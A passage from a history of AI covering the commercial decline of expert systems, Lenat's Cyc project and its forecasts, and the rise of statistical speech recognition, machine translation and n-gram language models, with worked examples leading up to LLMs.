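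Selling finished products did not guarantee success either. Palladian, another startup, charged $136,000 a copy for a program that advised manufacturers on strategy. Later the same year it sold the whole product to Carnegie Group for $30,000, and by 1990 Carnegie was offering a version for personal computers at $4,000. Palladian closed in 1989, after investors had put more than $20 million into it. Its founder blamed the program's price and dependence on Lisp. Phillips suspects that the program also relied too much on academic knowledge of business and too little on industry experience.

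Software that customers must fill with their own content can be a very good business, as Haigh's comparison with relational databases shows. Like expert-system shells, relational databases began as a disputed academic idea that startups with university connections turned into general-purpose software, and Oracle was one of the companies that sold them. One likely reason databases did better is that the firms buying them already had records of customers, stock and payments, while a firm buying a shell first had to get the rules from its experts and then needed people who could maintain them.

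Such people were scarce, which pushed up their wages. Most companies never developed the skills to use the software well, and Haigh treats this as the main reason the market proved unsustainable. His explanation fits what Schank had seen in 1984.

### The cost of keeping rules up to date

By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its internal expert systems and the equipment and software that ran them. If each person cost $100,000 a year, the team would have cost about $6 million a year, well below the $40 million a year that DEC claimed to save, so maintenance did not make XCON a failure. But a smaller company, with less to save, could not have afforded such a team.

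Some of the work came from the way rules interact, although in theory an engineer could add a rule without worrying about the others. In a comment on *AI memories*, a reader who had helped to bring XCON into use at DEC recalls that John McDermott would learn new rules from an expert and add them, and the program would go into an endless loop. People then spent hours finding the cause and adjusting the rules, only to hit the next loop. Eventually they added a counter that forced the rules to run in a fixed order, which gave up much of the flexibility that rules were supposed to provide. This is one person's memory from decades later, but it agrees with the analyst, who ranks the difficulty of debugging and maintaining rules first among the technical reasons for the industry's failure.

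The evidence that brittleness caused the collapse is weaker. A brittle system fails suddenly on cases just outside those it was built for. Senator lists brittleness among the main limitations of expert systems. The same reader, who later worked for a competitor, remembers programs for diagnosing faults in computer networks that gave absurd answers to slightly unfamiliar problems and could handle only a couple of network changes per second. Nobody seems to have counted how many systems companies dropped for this reason, and the one detailed follow-up study points mainly to other causes.

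### How many systems lasted

*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) followed up by telephone on a subset of the commercial expert systems listed in a catalogue compiled in 1987. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, and about a third were still thriving. Gill found that the most important reasons for failure were users who didn't accept the system, developers who left, trouble moving from development to maintenance, and changes in the company's priorities. Technical performance and cost were generally not the cause.

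Despite these reasons, the technology may still have been partly to blame. If a system stops being useful soon after its developer leaves, that is a management problem, but it also suggests that other people found the rules hard to understand and change. The catalogue covered only systems developed enough to be listed as commercial applications. Phillips reports that many more never got beyond a prototype, and brittleness would have done the most damage to those. The study also has no control group. A survival rate of a third over five years sounds poor, but it is hard to say how poor without knowing how many ordinary business programs from 1987 were still running in 1992.

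A later survey of published reports, *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)*, found 440 systems in use, and 97% of the papers dated from 1986 or later. Expert systems were therefore still going into service while the companies that sold the tools were failing. The survey cannot show how long the systems lasted, and companies are more likely to publish their successes.

Users also viewed the technology differently from investors. According to the trade newsletter Expert Systems Strategies, companies that bought expert-system products had, by around 1990, grown steadily more confident for three years because they had built a few systems and found that the technology worked. Most of their computing departments were still sceptical.

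### What survived under other names

The decline in AI as a field was deep and long. Attendance at AI conferences reached its low around 1999 and did not return to its 1986 level until the early 2010s. Feigenbaum shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, in 1994, and no one won it for AI again until Pearl in 2011.

Rule-based software lasted better than the "expert system" label. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, companies rebranded it as "business logic" during the 1990s, and rules also became central to network security. Oracle and other database makers added rule processing to their products. Neuron Data's software became a tool for managing business rules, and the company eventually became part of Fair Isaac, the credit-scoring firm. A group that left LMI in 1986 founded Gensym, which sold expert systems for running industrial processes. By 1999, Gensym had more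 than 250 employees and annual revenue of $35 million, more than three times LMI's 1984 revenue.

Phillips's title comes from a remark people in the industry made to her, that they stopped calling a program AI once it succeeded. This habit makes AI's record look worse than it was, because it leaves out the successes.

The boom failed as a business. Lisp machines disappeared as a product, investors in the companies that sold expert-system shells got little of what they had expected, and total sales fell far short of even the lowest forecasts. The method itself did much better in narrow jobs with stable rules, such as configuring orders or checking credit, where it usually became one part of a larger program.

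Expert systems failed to do what their promoters had promised, which was to replace scarce experts across a wide range of work. Better managers would have saved some of the companies, but they could not have fixed two of the faults the analyst lists in *AI memories*. The method assumed that some expert already knew the necessary rules, and it had no good way to learn from data. A company with millions of sales records could not use them to improve its rules, which the analyst thinks is why so few expert systems were built for marketing.

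## Cyc, the attempt to write down common sense

Expert systems were brittle, and filling them with knowledge was expensive, a problem researchers call the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought both problems arose because the programs contained almost no knowledge of the everyday world. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down. He ran it at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), an industrial consortium in Austin, Texas, formed to keep up with Japan. Cyc is the clearest example of a symbolic project with a stated plan for reaching general intelligence, and Lenat gave dates and costs for the plan.

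### The plan

Lenat's earlier program, AM, started with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding new ones. It surprised him hundreds of times, but its discoveries eventually dried up. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) attributed this to how little knowledge it had started with. They argued that a program can only learn something new by relating it to what it already knows, so one that starts with little learns slowly. They thought general knowledge would take just under a million entries, compared with the few hundred rules that Feigenbaum's specialist needed. One of the estimates behind that figure was based on the assumption that a person forms four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood.

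They proposed three stages, to take about three decades:

1. People write a large, broad knowledge base by hand.
2. Once it is big enough, the system learns faster by reading than people can add entries.
3. When it reaches the limits of what humans know, it learns by doing its own research.

Lenat imagined the second stage as a kind of schooling, with carefully graded readings and thought-provoking questions.

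Lenat thought Cyc could not start by reading, because writers leave out what everyone knows. One of his examples was "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. Lenat (1995) held in *CYC* that word statistics do not settle such questions. LLMs now settle them routinely, but no program of the 1980s could. He and Feigenbaum had also dismissed the wish "If only our neural net were big enough" as a hope for an easy way out.

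Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in an earlier article also called *CYC*, planned to start from a one-volume encyclopedia. They would encode about 400 very different articles themselves, along with the unstated knowledge needed to understand each one. Other staff would then add the remaining 30,000 or so by copying the entry for something similar and editing it. For example, the entry for one metal alloy could start as a copy of the entry for pewter.

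They also explained, using an example rather than a test, how this would make expert systems less brittle. Suppose a medical program has a rule that a patient has a symptom if they say yes when a doctor asks about it. The rule fails if the patient misunderstood, misremembered or lied. Builders of ordinary expert systems added such exceptions one at a time, usually after a mistake. Cyc would already have general entries about communication and memory, such as the requirement that the listener understand the question. The program could negate those conditions to list the exceptions itself.

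### How Cyc stores and uses knowledge

Cyc began with frames, which list labelled properties of each concept, such as the colour and hardness of a fuel. Frames were awkward for expressing statements like "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" or what someone believes. By the late 1980s the team had moved to CycL, a formal language based on logic. In CycL, "People love their children" becomes "for any x and y, if x is a person and x is the parent of y, then x loves y", written in logical notation.

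Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, work through an everyday inference. (Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of LLMs.) A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Cyc needs six rules:

- People love their children.
- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- Someone who sees an event knows who did it and what they did.
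- Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
- When something makes you happy, you smile.

The program assumes that the parent is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. In outline, the argument runs like this:

1. The first two rules together imply that people love their daughters, so this parent loves this girl.
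2. The parent saw the event, and so knows that the girl walked.
3. She had never walked before, so this was a significant accomplishment.
4. The parent knows that someone they love has accomplished something significant, and is therefore happy.
5. Happy people smile, which contradicts the assumption. Cyc concludes that the parent is smiling.

Nobody wrote a rule about parents and first steps, so Cyc chains together more general rules. If a user asks why it reached its conclusion, it shows that chain, as MYCIN did.

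The six rules give a strong argument for the conclusion but don't prove it, because every rule has exceptions. If each rule held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold together about 74% of the time. Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. Even if each step held 99% of the time, again independently, all hundred would hold together only about 37% of the time. Lenat and Marcus accept that long chains of usually true steps can lead to errors.

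Cyc handles conflicting rules mainly by collecting arguments on both sides and preferring the more specific ones. In Lenat and Marcus's example, most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc concludes that he speaks mainly Basque. The team originally gave every entry a numerical certainty, much as MYCIN's builders did, but this became unmanageable when dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Instead, an entry can state that one rule is more likely to hold than another.

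Cyc also divides its knowledge into contexts, each with its own assumptions. There are Jedi in the *Star Wars* context and none in the real-world one, and the two entries don't conflict. "You can usually see people's noses" assumes that there is some light, so anyone moving it to another context has to include that assumption. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts.

A general method for drawing every conclusion from statements in a language as rich as CycL is extremely slow, so the team stored the same knowledge in several forms and wrote specialised reasoners for common kinds of problem. One of them works out in advance which things lie inside which others, so Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without following a long chain of places. Cyc had 20 such reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

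### The forecasts and the results

The 1986 estimate below comes from the online encyclopedia article *Douglas Lenat*, and the 2016 remark comes from *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016).

| Year | What Lenat expected or claimed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 10 to 50 lightly trained people would enter nearly all of the encyclopedia from 1988 to 1993, in about 150 person-years | Larger teams generally got less done in total, and in 2023 people were still checking every entry by hand |
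| 1986 | Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that | By 2017 it had about 24 million rules and assertions, after 2,000 person-years |
| 1987 | Under a million entries would bring a significant gain in performance, for about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade's work | By 1995 it had about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written statements, and several prototype applications |
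| 1995 | Cyc was approaching the point where it could support language understanding and machine learning | In 2023 Lenat and Marcus wrote that its language understanding was often not good enough |
| 2016 | Lenat spoke of "the doneness of Cyc" | In 2023 they wrote that its knowledge was often not deep or broad enough |

Lenat's forecast for the first stage was fairly good. The team reached its million statements after eleven years, though a statement is a smaller unit than the entries he counted in 1987. He wrongly predicted that Cyc would then start to learn mainly by reading.

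Haigh later wrote in Communications of the ACM that Lenat estimated that encoding an encyclopedia would take about 2,000 person-years. That matches the upper end of the 1986 estimate, but Lenat's paper on the encyclopedia gives about 150 person-years for the staff entering articles, plus the core team's slower work on the first articles.

Haigh also writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC. These figures almost certainly describe the whole consortium. *Douglas Lenat* gives 400 as the number of people at MCC, with several dozen of them on Cyc. Lenat estimated the total effort from 1984 to 1995 at one person-century, an average of about nine people at a time. In a decade, 400 researchers would have put in 4,000 person-years. The $500 million also fits the whole consortium, since over ten years it comes to $125,000 a year for each of 400 people.

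Cycorp, which took over Cyc when it left MCC in the mid-1990s, says the project spent $100 million in its first decade. That would be about $1 million for each person-year Lenat counted, so his count probably left out many of the staff. A critical history on neonvagabond.xyz gives totals of $200 million and 2,000 person-years for about 30 million assertions. That works out to $100,000 per person-year, which is at least plausible.

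### What people used it for

By 1995 the team had a prototype that looked for impossible records in databases, such as employees hired before they were born. Cycorp later worked with the Cleveland Clinic on a genetics project for the US National Library of Medicine. Statistical analysis had produced many unreliable links between mutations and diseases. Cyc looked for a chain of biological causes that could explain each link, and some chains implied other facts about the patient that researchers could check against the records. Cycorp also lists a 2010 article on using Cyc to answer clinical researchers' questions.

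*Douglas Lenat* mentions uses in finance, energy and healthcare, and a mathematics teaching program called MathCraft. In 2016 the company Lucid was selling Cyc's technology. The history on neonvagabond.xyz estimates that military and intelligence agencies provided about half of Cycorp's funding before 2010, and that commercial work paid for all of it afterwards. Customers evidently found Cyc worth paying for in particular jobs, where expert systems also did best.

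### Why it did not start learning by reading

One explanation is that Cyc still had too little knowledge. Lenat and colleagues had allowed for this in 1985, writing that if Cyc failed to improve other AI programs, it might not be big enough yet. Without an upper limit, this could excuse any failure, but Lenat named a size in 1987, and the knowledge base has since grown to about thirty times that. Thirty times is a large margin, even though the number of rules is a poor measure of knowledge. For example, adding one general rule to the biologists' classification of species saved the team from writing roughly 100 million separate rules, such as that a moose is not a mouse.

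Haigh suggests that Cyc fell short partly because a single consistent knowledge base proved impossible. By 1995 the team had largely got round this problem by letting contexts contradict one another. But this means people must decide which contexts each new entry belongs in, and Cyc needs further rules about when a conclusion from one context holds in another. The extra work helps to explain why progress was slow, but not why Cyc never learned to read well.

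The evidence on slow reasoning is stronger and comes from Lenat himself. Cyc kept a general theorem prover as a last resort for when no specialised reasoner could help. In about 2013, the team switched it off after noticing that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. In practice, Cyc could solve a problem only if one of its specialised reasoners could make progress on it. When a new application ran too slowly, the team asked human experts how they did the task so quickly and often wrote another reasoner from the answers. The knowledge acquisition bottleneck therefore applied to methods as well as facts, because people had to supply both.

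Too little outside testing made all of this harder to see. In 1985 the team chose a good measure of progress, the number of new common-sense entries that each new article required. Each article then needed dozens, and the team expected this to fall to about one entry for every ten articles. Lenat's 1995 article gives no figure for it. In that article he asked how far users would get with something simpler than Cyc, and answered "Nobody knows". In 2023 Lenat and Marcus still argued from examples, without scores on tests that other systems had taken. Weak testing may have let the project go on for decades without anyone establishing what was wrong, though it was not the reason Cyc failed to learn to read.

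### Lenat's defence, and Cyc since his death

Lenat and Marcus argue that Cyc and LLMs have opposite strengths. An LLM produces plausible text about almost anything, but it can invent facts and cannot reliably show where an answer came from. Cyc covers less and converses badly, but it records every step of an argument and the source of every rule. For medical and other high-stakes decisions, they think a trustworthy system needs both.

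They suggest several ways of combining Cyc with LLMs. Cyc could check an LLM's statements for falsehoods, or generate millions of common-sense statements to train one. An LLM could also translate English into CycL, which would finally let Cyc use written text. They tried this with GPT-3, an early LLM, on a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked nearly right, but it said that the date had touched the object. They hoped that Cyc could repair such errors more easily than it could translate the English unaided.

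The argument for traceable reasoning is good, and it does not depend on the particular mistakes chatbots made in 2023. But the proposal gives up an important part of the original plan. Lenat had expected hand-written knowledge to make it possible for Cyc to read, and he was now looking to a system that had learned from text to do the reading for it.

Lenat died at the end of August 2023, a month after finishing the paper. According to its website, Cycorp is still in business in Austin, selling machine reasoning with a staff of computer scientists, logicians and language specialists. It is hard to tell from the company's own description how much work it still does or whether anyone there is pursuing Lenat's larger aim.

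## How statistical systems learn from text

Lenat and his staff spent decades trying to give Cyc enough knowledge to read. Meanwhile, other researchers built programs that recognised speech and translated text with almost no information about what words mean. Knight's *Automating Knowledge Acquisition for Machine Translation* describes the approach that AI courses then taught, in which a program works out the meaning of a sentence, writes it in a logical language and translates that into the target language. To translate "John saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York" correctly, the program needs the fact that canyons don't fly. Knight reckoned that an AI scientist could easily spend two months on that sentence. Statistical programs estimate which sentence is most probable without working out what it means.

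### One formula for speech and translation

Suppose someone says an English sentence e, and a computer has only a recording of the sound, f. Many sentences could have produced a similar sound. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the probability of each one:

P(e|f) = P(e) × P(f|e) / P(f)

Here P(e|f) means the probability of e given f. Since P(f) is the same for every candidate, the program can ignore it and look for the sentence with the largest P(e) × P(f|e). The first factor, which comes from the language model, is the probability that someone would say e. The second is the probability of the sound f if someone says e. According to *Speech Recognition* (2013), a handbook chapter, James Baker and teams at IBM and AT&T developed this framework in the 1970s and 1980s.

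Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, applied the same formula to translating French into English. Here f is a French sentence, and the program looks for the English sentence most likely to have produced it. The second factor becomes the translation model.

The two factors help resolve different kinds of uncertainty. In one of Knight's examples, "Bears hibernate" sounds much like "bare cyber Nate", so P(f|e) is similar for both and the choice depends on P(e). "Underline it" and "Emphasize it" are both ordinary English, so P(e) is similar for both. But Spanish speakers who mean "emphasize" usually write "acentuar", so if the Spanish verb is "subrayar", P(f|e) is much higher for "underline".

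A statistical system can translate French into English using a translation model that estimates the probability of the French sentence given a possible English one. Working in this direction allows the translation model to be crude. It can give a high probability to French words in the wrong order, which does little harm because the French sentence is already given and a separate language model handles the English word order. *Statistical Machine Translation* (Rudzicz and Pou-Prom, 2019) attributes a translation's fidelity to the translation model and its naturalness to the language model.

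### Estimating P(e) by counting

The probability of a sentence is the probability of its first word, times that of the second word given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. Most long runs of words never occur twice, so nobody can estimate these probabilities by counting how often each word follows its full history, meaning all the words before it. Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech group, described the solution as sorting histories into classes and treating all those in a class alike. A two-word, or bigram, model groups histories that end in the same word, and a three-word model groups those that end in the same two words.

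In Knight's collection of English text, "oil" followed "Arabian" 62 times out of 471, so P(oil|Arabian) is 13%. "Minister" followed "Arabian oil" 8 times out of 25, or 32%.

A whole model can fit in a few lines if the collection has only three sentences:

- the house is small
- the house is blue
- the flower is blue

All three sentences start with "the". "House" follows "the" twice and "flower" follows it once, so P(house|the) is 2/3 and P(flower|the) is 1/3. "Is" always follows the noun. After "is", "blue" has a probability of 2/3 and "small" 1/3, and the sentence then ends. The probability of "the house is blue" is therefore 1 × 2/3 × 1 × 2/3 × 1 = 4/9. "The flower is small" has a probability of 1 × 1/3 × 1 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/9, even though it is not one of the three sentences.

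"The small flower is blue" gets a probability of zero, the same as complete gibberish, because "small" never follows "the" in the collection. A single unseen pair makes the whole product zero, and in real text most possible pairs are unseen. Smoothing fixes this by taking some probability from the pairs that occurred and giving it to those that didn't. Graham's spam filter avoided the same problem by keeping every word's probability above 0 and below 1.

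The simplest kind of smoothing adds one to every count. Here, "the" could be followed by any of the six words or by the end of the sentence, which makes seven possibilities. "The" occurred three times, so each probability becomes (count + 1)/(3 + 7). Adding 0.1 instead gives (count + 0.1)/(3 + 0.7).

| What follows "the" | Count | No smoothing | Adding 1 | Adding 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| house | 2 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
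| flower | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| each of the other five | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Adding one to every count gives half of the total probability to word sequences that never appeared in the text. Singh (2024) makes the same objection in *N-Grams and Language Models*. Adding 0.1 shifts less probability, but it still makes "the small" no more likely than "the is". Better methods also use shorter histories. With backoff, a program that has too few examples of a three-word sequence uses the two-word estimate. With interpolation, it mixes the one-, two- and three-word estimates, using weights it sets on text left out of the counting.

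Brown and colleagues tested how much a three-word model captures. They split 38 short sentences into separate words and used the model to find the most probable order for each set. This restored 24 sentences exactly and kept the meaning of 8 more. One of the failures turned "In our organization research has two missions" into "In our missions research organization has two".

They also measured their models by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model has to choose between at each step. On text with a 1,000-word vocabulary, their two-word model had a perplexity of about 78 and a three-word model about 9, so longer histories clearly help. But 1,000 words can form a million different pairs and a billion different triples, so as histories get longer, the text soon contains too few examples of each sequence to count.

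### Learning translations from two sentence pairs

IBM needed the same texts in English and French for its translation model. The Canadian parliament keeps its proceedings in both languages by law, and IBM obtained about 100 million words of them in each. A program paired the sentences, mainly by length, and extracted about three million pairs, about 99% of which were translations of each other.

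Nobody had marked which French word went with which English word, so IBM's program had to estimate both these links and the translation probabilities. It started from a guess at the probabilities, used them to work out the likely links, and then re-estimated the probabilities by counting those links. It repeated these two steps, a method known as expectation-maximisation (EM).

IBM's simplest translation model, Model 1, ignores word order and links each French word to one English word. The example below is a cut-down version of one that Koehn (2008) uses in a lecture:

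- the house / la maison
- the flower / la fleur

There are three French words, so each English word starts with a probability of 1/3 for each of them.

In the first pair, "la" could come from "the" or "house". The first round treats the two as equally likely, so each gets half a count. The count for "maison" is split the same way, and so are the counts for both French words in the second pair.

- "The" collects 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for "la", 1/2 for "maison" and 1/2 for "fleur", a total of 2. Dividing by the total gives P(la|the) = 1/2, with 1/4 for each of the others.
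- "House" collects 1/2 for "la" and 1/2 for "maison", so each gets a probability of 1/2.

In the second round, "la" in the first pair still splits evenly, because its probability is 1/2 given either English word. "Maison" now has a probability of 1/4 given "the" and 1/2 given "house", so the share for "the" is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3 and the share for "house" is 2/3. The second pair works the same way, with "fleur" and "flower".

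- "The" collects 1 for "la", 1/3 for "maison" and 1/3 for "fleur", a total of 5/3. So P(la|the) = 1/(5/3) = 0.6.
- "House" collects 1/2 for "la" and 2/3 for "maison", a total of 7/6. So P(maison|house) = (2/3)/(7/6) = 4/7, or about 0.57.

| Probability | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "la" given "the" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| "maison" given "the" | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
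| "maison" given "house" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| "la" given "house" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

The figures for the right translations keep rising towards 1. The first two rounds match those in the University of Melbourne's *Workshop exercises* (2019), which use two Spanish sentence pairs with the same structure. Rudzicz and Pou-Prom let each English word produce exactly one French word, and their figures reach 2/3 in the second round.

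According to *Model 1 EM example*, a University of Massachusetts teaching note, the first round only counts how often words turn up together. The second round can do more because it uses the results of the first. By then, "the" has spread its probability over three French words, so it explains "maison" less well than "house" does.

The full 1990 system also had figures for how many French words each English word tends to produce and where in the sentence those French words tend to go. In one experiment, Brown and colleagues used 40,000 sentence pairs to estimate 81 million figures, mostly for the possible pairings of 9,000 English words with 9,000 French ones. The most probable translations of "the" were "le", at 0.61, and "la", at 0.18. "Not" usually produced two words, "ne" and "pas".

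The program gave "bravo" a probability of 0.992 as the French translation of "hear", because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" when they approve and French-speaking members shout "Bravo!" It also gave "hear" a slightly better than even chance of producing no French word, since two uses of "hear" usually correspond to one "bravo". The program learns how people used a word in its training text, so these probabilities suit parliamentary debate but would badly mistranslate a sentence about hearing a noise.

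With these figures, the program has to find the best English sentence, and there are far too many to try. IBM's program kept a list of partial translations and extended the most promising ones. This could miss the best sentence, but the researchers could partly tell where a mistake came from. If a wrong translation scored higher than the human one, the error was in the model, and if it scored lower, the search had missed a better-scoring translation.

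### Bayesian networks

MYCIN's team had turned away from probability theory because they lacked the figures it required. Pearl's Bayesian networks reduced the number of figures needed. A person draws arrows between items, usually from causes to their effects, and each item then needs only its probabilities given its direct causes.

In the burglar alarm example that caused trouble for certainty factors, arrows run from "burglary" and "earthquake" to "alarm", and from "earthquake" to "radio report". Listing the probability of every combination of these four yes-or-no items takes 15 separate figures. The network needs eight: one each for burglary and earthquake, four for the alarm (one for each combination of its causes) and two for the report. The difference grows quickly with the number of items. With 30 items, the full list has more than a billion figures, while a network in which nothing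 has more than three direct causes needs at most 240.

Suppose that burglaries and earthquakes each happen on one night in 1,000. A burglary always sets off the alarm, an earthquake does so half the time, and nothing else does. On any given night, the probability of an alarm with a burglary is 0.001, and the probability of an alarm without one is about 0.0005. If the alarm goes off, the chance that there has been a burglary is therefore 0.001/0.0015, or about 67%.

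Suppose the radio then reports an earthquake, and such reports are always right. Given the earthquake, the probability of a burglary and an alarm is still 0.1%, but the probability of an alarm without a burglary is now about 50%, so the chance of a burglary falls to about 0.2%. If nobody knew whether the alarm had gone off, the report would leave the chance of a burglary at 0.1%. Rules like MYCIN's could not give both results.

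The network's probabilities can come from experts or from data. The program then follows the laws of probability and needs no improvised scoring formula. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Russell comparing Pearl's work to George Boole's, which did the same for logic. The network can also support a conclusion by showing the links behind it, because each link means something to the person who drew it.

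But somebody has to know enough about the subject to draw the links in a Bayesian network, which is part of the old knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Nobody could draw a diagram of everything that makes a person choose one word over another. IBM's two-word model is formally a Bayesian network too, one in which the only cause of each word is the word before it. This is an absurd theory of how people speak, but a program can estimate all the model's probabilities by counting. Pearl has dismissed recent data-driven methods as "just fitting a curve to data".

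### What people still designed, and what the systems couldn't do

People designed much of these statistical systems by hand. Speech recognisers used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states, each with probabilities for the sounds it produces and for the state that comes next. Paul explains in *Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models* that nobody knew how to choose the form of such a model automatically. Researchers chose it from their knowledge of the subject and then set its numbers from data. IBM's early speech system also had a pronunciation dictionary. According to Knight, later versions of IBM's translation system used bilingual dictionaries as well as parliamentary text.

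IBM's researchers also assumed that each French word comes from a single English word, and more text could not correct this mistake. The English "to go" is one word in French, "aller", but the model could only link "aller" to "go" and treat "to" as producing nothing. It also handled every form of a word separately, so examples of "va" ("goes") did not help it with "vont" ("go", with "they").

Links between distant words were a bigger problem. Knight mentions that IBM's early system preferred "people with luggage is here" to "people with luggage are here". "Luggage is" is far more common than "luggage are", and a two-word model predicts the verb from only the word before it, so it ignores "people". A model with a longer history still misses links beyond its range. Jurafsky and Martin open their chapter *N-gram Language Models* (2026) with a sentence generated by a three-word model of Jane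 Austen's novels, which includes "with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed". Any three words in a row are plausible, but the sentence as a whole makes no sense.

In the 1950s, the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that models of short word sequences miss links between distant words, since a speaker can put a clause of any length between a subject and its verb. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2007) explains why engineers used short sequences anyway. In their experience, attempts to handle distant links fixed a few unusual sentences but caused errors in more of the ordinary ones. Church, who had helped lead the turn to statistics, still wanted students to learn Chomsky's objections, because he expected the easy gains from short sequences to run out.

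These systems also could not give reasons as MYCIN did. A researcher could look up any figure in the tables of IBM's translator, which is how the team found "bravo". But the figures show only which words tended to go together, so a user who asked why the program chose a translation would get only a list of probabilities.

### From word counts to LLMs

Most LLMs still start by learning to predict the next word. Jurafsky and Martin introduce the task with "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", which might continue with "blue" or "clear" but probably not "refrigerator". An LLM gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. During training, its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 13% gives a penalty of about 2.0, and 50% gives about 0.7. Training adjusts the network's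 weights to lower the average penalty. Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of that average, so IBM's measure from 1990 still applies.

A neural network has replaced the table of counts and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Training tends to give similar lists to words that people use in similar ways, so examples of "va" now help the network learn "vont". The network can also give a sensible probability to a pair of words that never appeared together in its training text, so smoothing is no longer a separate step.

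In a transformer, an operation called attention lets each position in the text draw on every earlier position that fits in the model's window. The network calculates from the words themselves how much weight to give each earlier one. After "people with luggage", it can draw on "people" and give "are" a higher probability than "is", without anyone having written a rule about subjects and verbs. The windows of the largest current models hold hundreds of thousands of words, while a three-word model uses only the previous two. Church was right that researchers would have to deal with links between distant words, and learning eventually handled them better than hand-written grammar had.

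LLMs don't need IBM's reversed formula either. A user can put the French sentence at the start of the text and ask for a translation, and the model continues the text in English. The network estimates P(e|f) directly, so a single model replaces IBM's separate models of P(e) and P(f|e).

The amount of training text has grown enormously. In the 1970s, IBM's speech group had trouble finding enough machine-readable English text. Its best source, according to Haigh, was about 100 million words of legal documents that the company had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust actions. Developers now train LLMs on trillions of words from web pages, books and computer code. This text includes translations, so developers don't have to build a separate collection of matched sentences for translation, though they may still add one.

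The other big change is that developers train a model further after it has learned to continue text. A model without this training may answer a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers, then on judgements by people or other models about which of two answers is better. For mathematics and programming, they also have the model attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, and adjust its weights to make successful attempts more likely. IBM's program adjusted its figures only to fit text that people had already written. An LLM still produces its answers one token at a time, but some of its training now depends on whether the finished answer is right.

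## How statistical methods won over the field

In 1988 IBM's speech group submitted its first translation results to COLING, a leading computational linguistics conference. Jelinek's *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) quotes part of an anonymous review dated 1 March 1988. The reviewer wrote that the statistical approach to translation went back to 1949 and that everyone had recognised it as mistaken by 1950. The reviewer added that "the crude force of computers is not science" and that the paper was outside the conference's scope.

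Jelinek calls this a rejection, but COLING published the paper that August. Way prints the same review in *A critique of Statistical Machine Translation*. Peter Brown, the COLING paper's first author, had kept the review on his office wall. Way praises the conference organisers for their open-mindedness.

Other researchers were no more welcoming. Way collected memories of a talk Brown gave at a translation conference the same year. Pierre Isabelle remembers people shaking their heads and grunting in disbelief. He also remembers a chaotic question session, because nobody had understood the talk well enough to object to it properly. Researchers from Eurotra, a large European rule-based project, laughed the method off as word-by-word translation. Isabelle also thinks Brown predicted the end of rule-based translation research, though he is unsure when Brown said it. Brown denies it and says he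 wanted to set up a sound mathematical framework to which linguists could add their knowledge.

The reviewer was right that the idea was old and that most experts had abandoned it. In 1969 Chomsky called the probability of a sentence "an entirely useless" notion, and Ney (2012), in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, says that most specialists in language processing and AI agreed with him. But researchers in the 1950s had far too little text and computing power to test the method properly, so they dismissed it without much evidence.

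### Speech and grammar

Statistical methods had already won in speech recognition. ARPA (now DARPA) began a six-year speech project in 1971, and most of its teams used hand-written rules and stored templates. Jelinek thinks the best system was clearly Dragon, which James and Janet Baker built with hidden Markov models while they were graduate students. He gives no scores, and he was not a neutral judge, since IBM hired the Bakers at his group's urging. IBM's group also thought ARPA's measure of task difficulty was misleading and introduced perplexity instead.

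The case for statistical methods was stronger by the end of the 1980s. Brill and Mooney, in an overview of learning from text, report that IBM's statistical methods outperformed earlier knowledge-based ones during that decade. Church and Mercer (1993) describe a consensus among speech researchers that statistical methods did better. IBM's Tangora system had a vocabulary of 5,000 words and by 1984 could transcribe sentences about as fast as people read them aloud. However, speakers had to pause between words, and IBM had to train the system separately for each speaker.

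IBM's researchers thought their three-word model was crude and were sure a grammatical one would be better. A linguist in the group offered to "make a little grammar" but never did. In 1987 the group commissioned Lancaster University to build a large English treebank, a collection of sentences marked with their grammatical structure. They wanted quantity more than quality and preferred ordinary native speakers to linguists, expecting the mistakes to cancel out. Local housewives did the marking, led by someone who had dropped out of high school.

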